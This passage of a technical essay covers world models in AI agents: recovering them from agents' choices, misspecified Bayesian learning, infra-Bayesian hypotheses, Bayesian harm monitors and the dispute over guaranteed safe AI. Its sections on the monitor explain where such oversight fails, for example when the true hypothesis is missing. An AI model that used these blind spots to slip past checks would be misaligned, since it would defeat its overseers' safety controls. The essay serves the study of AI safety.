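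Wentworth instead adds conditions under which an agent has to store a real model. The agent receives information before it learns its task, and it must act optimally while storing as little as possible. The possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one task. The agent then has to store exactly its probabilities for the state of the system, because with less it would act suboptimally in some task and with more it would use memory it doesn't need.

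Conant and Ashby briefly consider systems whose statistics change slowly. The theorem then holds for any period in which the statistics are roughly constant, so the regulator needs a model that changes over time. They do not explain how the regulator would keep that model up to date.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, which is 80% of it when δ is 0.2.

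Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities. They do this by setting goals that make the agent choose between two bets. Suppose that when a service is down, restarting the connection works with probability 0.9. The agent has to restart it in 100 outages, and its first action commits it to predicting either that at most k restarts will work or that more than k will.

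A perfect agent chooses the more likely prediction. It bets on "more than k" for every k up to 89 and switches to "at most k" at 90, which reveals a success rate of about 90%. An agent with a failure rate of 20% can choose the less likely prediction only when the two are almost equally likely. Here that happens only at k = 90, so this agent switches at 90 or 91.

In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

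√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each restart involves two sub-goals and the initial bet adds one, so 100 restarts make a goal of depth 201. For P = 0.9 and a perfect agent, the bound is 3 percentage points at that depth and 0.3 points at a depth of 20,001. A failure rate of 75% only doubles these figures, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

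The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all one-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested a version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

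| Depth of goals | Agent trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average. Most of the error that remains at depth 600 probably comes from the agents themselves. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table.

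However, these agents used an explicit model to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model develop one. The theorem implies that they must if they are capable enough, but not that they use it for planning.

### What the theorem leaves open after a change

Suppose the restart's success rate falls from 90% to 60% after training, and the agent's policy stays the same. The agent still bets that more than 80 of 100 restarts will work, and almost always loses. It no longer meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem implies nothing about its model of the new environment. An observer who applied the method would still recover a rate of about 90%.

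If an agent remains capable after its environment changes, the theorem implies that it has acquired an accurate model of the changed environment. The theorem does not show how an agent could detect the change or how much experience it would need to adapt.

Two later papers relax other assumptions but still assume fixed transition probabilities when recovering a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to partially observed environments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, instead of on every goal.

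*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of change. Its agent faces one of several environments without being told which. If two of them require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must reach that state with different memories in each. If every good policy passes through the state, and the agent's total loss is at most a tenth of the loss from taking the wrong action there, the total variation distance between its memories in the two environments must be at least 0.8. But the environment stays the same throughout each episode, so the result does not cover one that changes after the agent has identified it.

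Adapting to new environments also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, where one affects the other. An agent can pursue any goal perfectly using the transition probabilities, but these usually do not show which variable affects which. The agent needs to know which affects which to predict what will happen to one variable when an outside event directly changes the other.

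### Why the truth may not be among the hypotheses

Even an agent that keeps learning can only choose among the models it can represent. Much of Bayesian learning theory assumes realizability, meaning that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start. If the agent gives it none, the model is misspecified.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why an agent inside its environment can't assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the models it can hold. An exact model of the environment would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, leaving no room for anything else. To be uncertain in the standard Bayesian way, the agent would need such a model for every way the environment could be. An agent that predicts only a remote service doesn't have to model itself in this way, but the service may still depend on more machines, people and programs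 than the agent can represent.

Other agents make the problem harder. If two agents learn to predict each other, each needs hypotheses that include an agent as complex as itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a set of hypotheses that meets this requirement. It gives the agents access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the same problem for agents that are part of the environment they predict.

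Bayesian learning still has one guarantee when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Its loss on each observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that observation. If the agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, its total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, however long it runs and whatever the data. The agent therefore predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, though that hypothesis may predict poorly.

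### Learning the closest wrong model

If every hypothesis is wrong, the posterior usually concentrates on the ones closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart prove this for independent observations under broad conditions. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi credits Berk with the early results and extends them to observations that depend on each other.

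The closest model can still be useless. Suppose a program sends its calls to two servers in turn, one working and one broken, so that every second call fails. The program's hypotheses treat calls as independent coin flips with an unknown failure rate. For a failure rate q, the average loss per call is

−½ ln(q) − ½ ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.693 nats. At q = 0.6 it is 0.714. After 1,000 calls, this small difference favours 0.5 over 0.6 by a factor of about 700 million. If the program starts with all rates equally likely, its 95% range is about 47% to 53% after 1,000 calls and 49.9% to 50.1% after a million.

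The program predicts the long-run failure rate correctly, but its predictions for individual calls are uninformative. It gives each call a 50% chance of failure, although the result is already certain. This leads to bad decisions. If the program retries each failed payment once, it predicts that 25% of payments will fail, but none do, because the next call always reaches the working server.

A monitor that compares failure rates would not find the error. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) discusses the same pattern in weather that alternates between rain and sunshine. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, because it rains on half of the days. A forecaster who knows the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0% is calibrated too. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

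Foster and Hart also describe a way to correct poor forecasts that works for any sequence of data: replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones. The corrected forecasts quickly approach 100% and 0%. But if the forecaster says 50% every day, the corrected forecasts stay near 50%, because the method cannot distinguish between days with the same forecast.

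To find the error, the monitor has to divide the data differently. *On Individual Risk* (2014) suggests checking only every second day. On those days the average forecast is 50%, but it either always rains or never does. An engineer would have to think of this check, and could then add the pattern to the model. If the program had given the alternating pattern a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, about 20 calls would have made it roughly 1,000 times as likely as the coin flips.

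Adding memory does not always make the model exact. Shalizi uses a process that produces blocks of ones, always of even length, separated by zeros. To predict when a block can end, the agent must know whether the number of ones so far in the block is odd or even. A Markov chain that uses only the last ten results lacks this information when all ten are ones, and any fixed memory length has the same problem. A longer memory can bring the chain as close to the process as desired, but the match is never exact.

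*Embedded Agency* warns that the posterior may also fail to settle. Suppose calls fail at random half the time, but the program considers only failure rates of 40% and 60%. Both are equally wrong, so the evidence favours first one and then the other. After 10,000 calls, there is about a 90% chance that the program favours one rate by more than 150 to 1, and it will eventually become just as confident in the other. These shifts in belief would make a stable environment look as if it were changing.

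### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, represents each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. For example, a hypothesis might be that a service fails in 3% to 5% of calls, with no assumption about what determines the rate at any moment. This can be true even if the rate depends on thousands of things that the agent cannot represent. The agent then needs a true description of only part of its environment.

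An agent that uses a robust MDP also plans for the worst case within a set, but engineers usually choose that set in advance. An infra-Bayesian agent considers many sets and learns which ones fit the data. For each set, it aims to do nearly as well as the best policy would in that set's worst case.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove that agents can achieve this in some bandit problems and in reinforcement learning with a limited number of states and actions. The environment's distribution can be any member of the true set at every step, and it can depend on what the agent has done. The regret they can guarantee is higher than the lowest that might be possible, and they do not address how much computation the agent would need.

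The guarantee can also be much weaker than what the agent could have achieved. Suppose service B always fails in 6% of calls. Under one hypothesis, service A fails in 3% to 5% of calls, and under another, it fails in 3% to 10%. The agent starts with A. If A then fails in 9% of calls for long enough to rule out the first hypothesis, the agent switches to B, because 6% is better than a worst case of 10%. If A soon returns to 4% for good, the agent may still stay with B forever. Its regret by this measure is zero, because 6% is the best failure rate it can guarantee under the second hypothesis.

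The approach still requires one of the sets to be true. As with interval models, wider sets make this more likely but promise less.

### Bounding the chance of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep ordinary hypotheses but use them more cautiously. Before the agent acts, a monitor estimates the chance that the action will cause harm. It bases this estimate on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than on an average over all hypotheses.

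For example, suppose a robot is about to enter a room, and its monitor has three hypotheses:

| Posterior probability | Chance of harm under this hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% |
| 4.99% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.06%, but a monitor that still considers the third hypothesis plausible reports 40% and blocks the action.

The monitor needs a rule for when it can safely ignore a hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has prior probability p, there is at most a 1% chance that its posterior will ever fall below p/100. This is because, as with the change detectors based on betting, the prior divided by the posterior behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets against the truth. If engineers assume that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least 1 in 1,000, the monitor can ignore every hypothesis with a posterior below 1 in 100,000, and with 99% confidence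 the reported risk will never be lower than the true risk. Unlike a regret bound, this guarantee covers each action separately.

The bound holds even if observations are dependent and the environment changes, provided the hypotheses describe the change. Allowing for change makes the monitor more cautious, though, because each possible time of change needs its own hypothesis. If a change could come at any of 10,000 steps, the true hypothesis may start with a prior 10,000 times smaller, so the threshold has to fall by the same factor. The monitor must then consider many more far-fetched hypotheses, and some of them may predict disaster from almost any action. If a hypothesis predicts disaster only from an action the agent has never taken, no observation counts against it, so its posterior may never fall.

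If the true hypothesis is missing from the monitor's set, the bound can fail completely. Suppose an action does harm whenever the next call fails, and the monitor models the alternating servers as coin flips. After enough calls, every plausible hypothesis gives a risk close to 50%, but the true risk is 100% before every second call.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers verify advanced AI systems against an explicit model of the world. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification according to the model. This proposal extends the argument S, D ⊨ R from the first section, with the world model in place of D. ModelPlex already applies a similar approach to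 small systems such as a water tank.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to the model. For the most serious dangers, such as engineered diseases, he says nobody has an accurate enough model of the cells and people involved, or could measure their current state in enough detail to use one. He expects proofs to offer, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

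Supporters of the proposal reply that an incomplete model can still be safe to use. Engineers design bridges using cautious limits for load and material strength, without modelling every atom. A world model could likewise give ranges instead of exact predictions, and a monitor could switch to a fallback if observations left those ranges. Developers could also start with well-understood tasks, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

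This reply is convincing where engineers can justify the limits, as on a grid, where physical laws and equipment ratings restrict what can happen. The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose agent that deals with people and other software, because nobody knows which ranges would be wide enough. Very wide ranges would rule out almost every useful action. A monitor may also detect a departure from the model too late, as with the water tank.

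Richens and colleagues suggest getting better models from the agents themselves. They acknowledge that AI systems may become capable faster than people learn to model the environments those systems act in. But if every capable agent contains an accurate model of its environment, developers could extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would also become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

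However, the extracted model may be least reliable for rare events, which matter most for safety. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the theorem allows an error of about 3 in 1,000 in the model's estimate, even for a perfect agent with goals of depth 201, so a model that gave the accident zero probability would be within the bound. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with imperfect performance or limited goals need not learn such unlikely transitions.

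By 2026, researchers had extended the theory much further than the models. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple has led a programme on guaranteed safe AI, funded the extension by Cifuentes. But Richens and colleagues recovered a model of only 20 states, and Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems in a grid world. The verified controllers from the earlier section cover water tanks, simple cars and single robots. These examples suggest that verification can work for a well-understood machine, but they do not resolve Dickson's objection about agents that act in the wider world.
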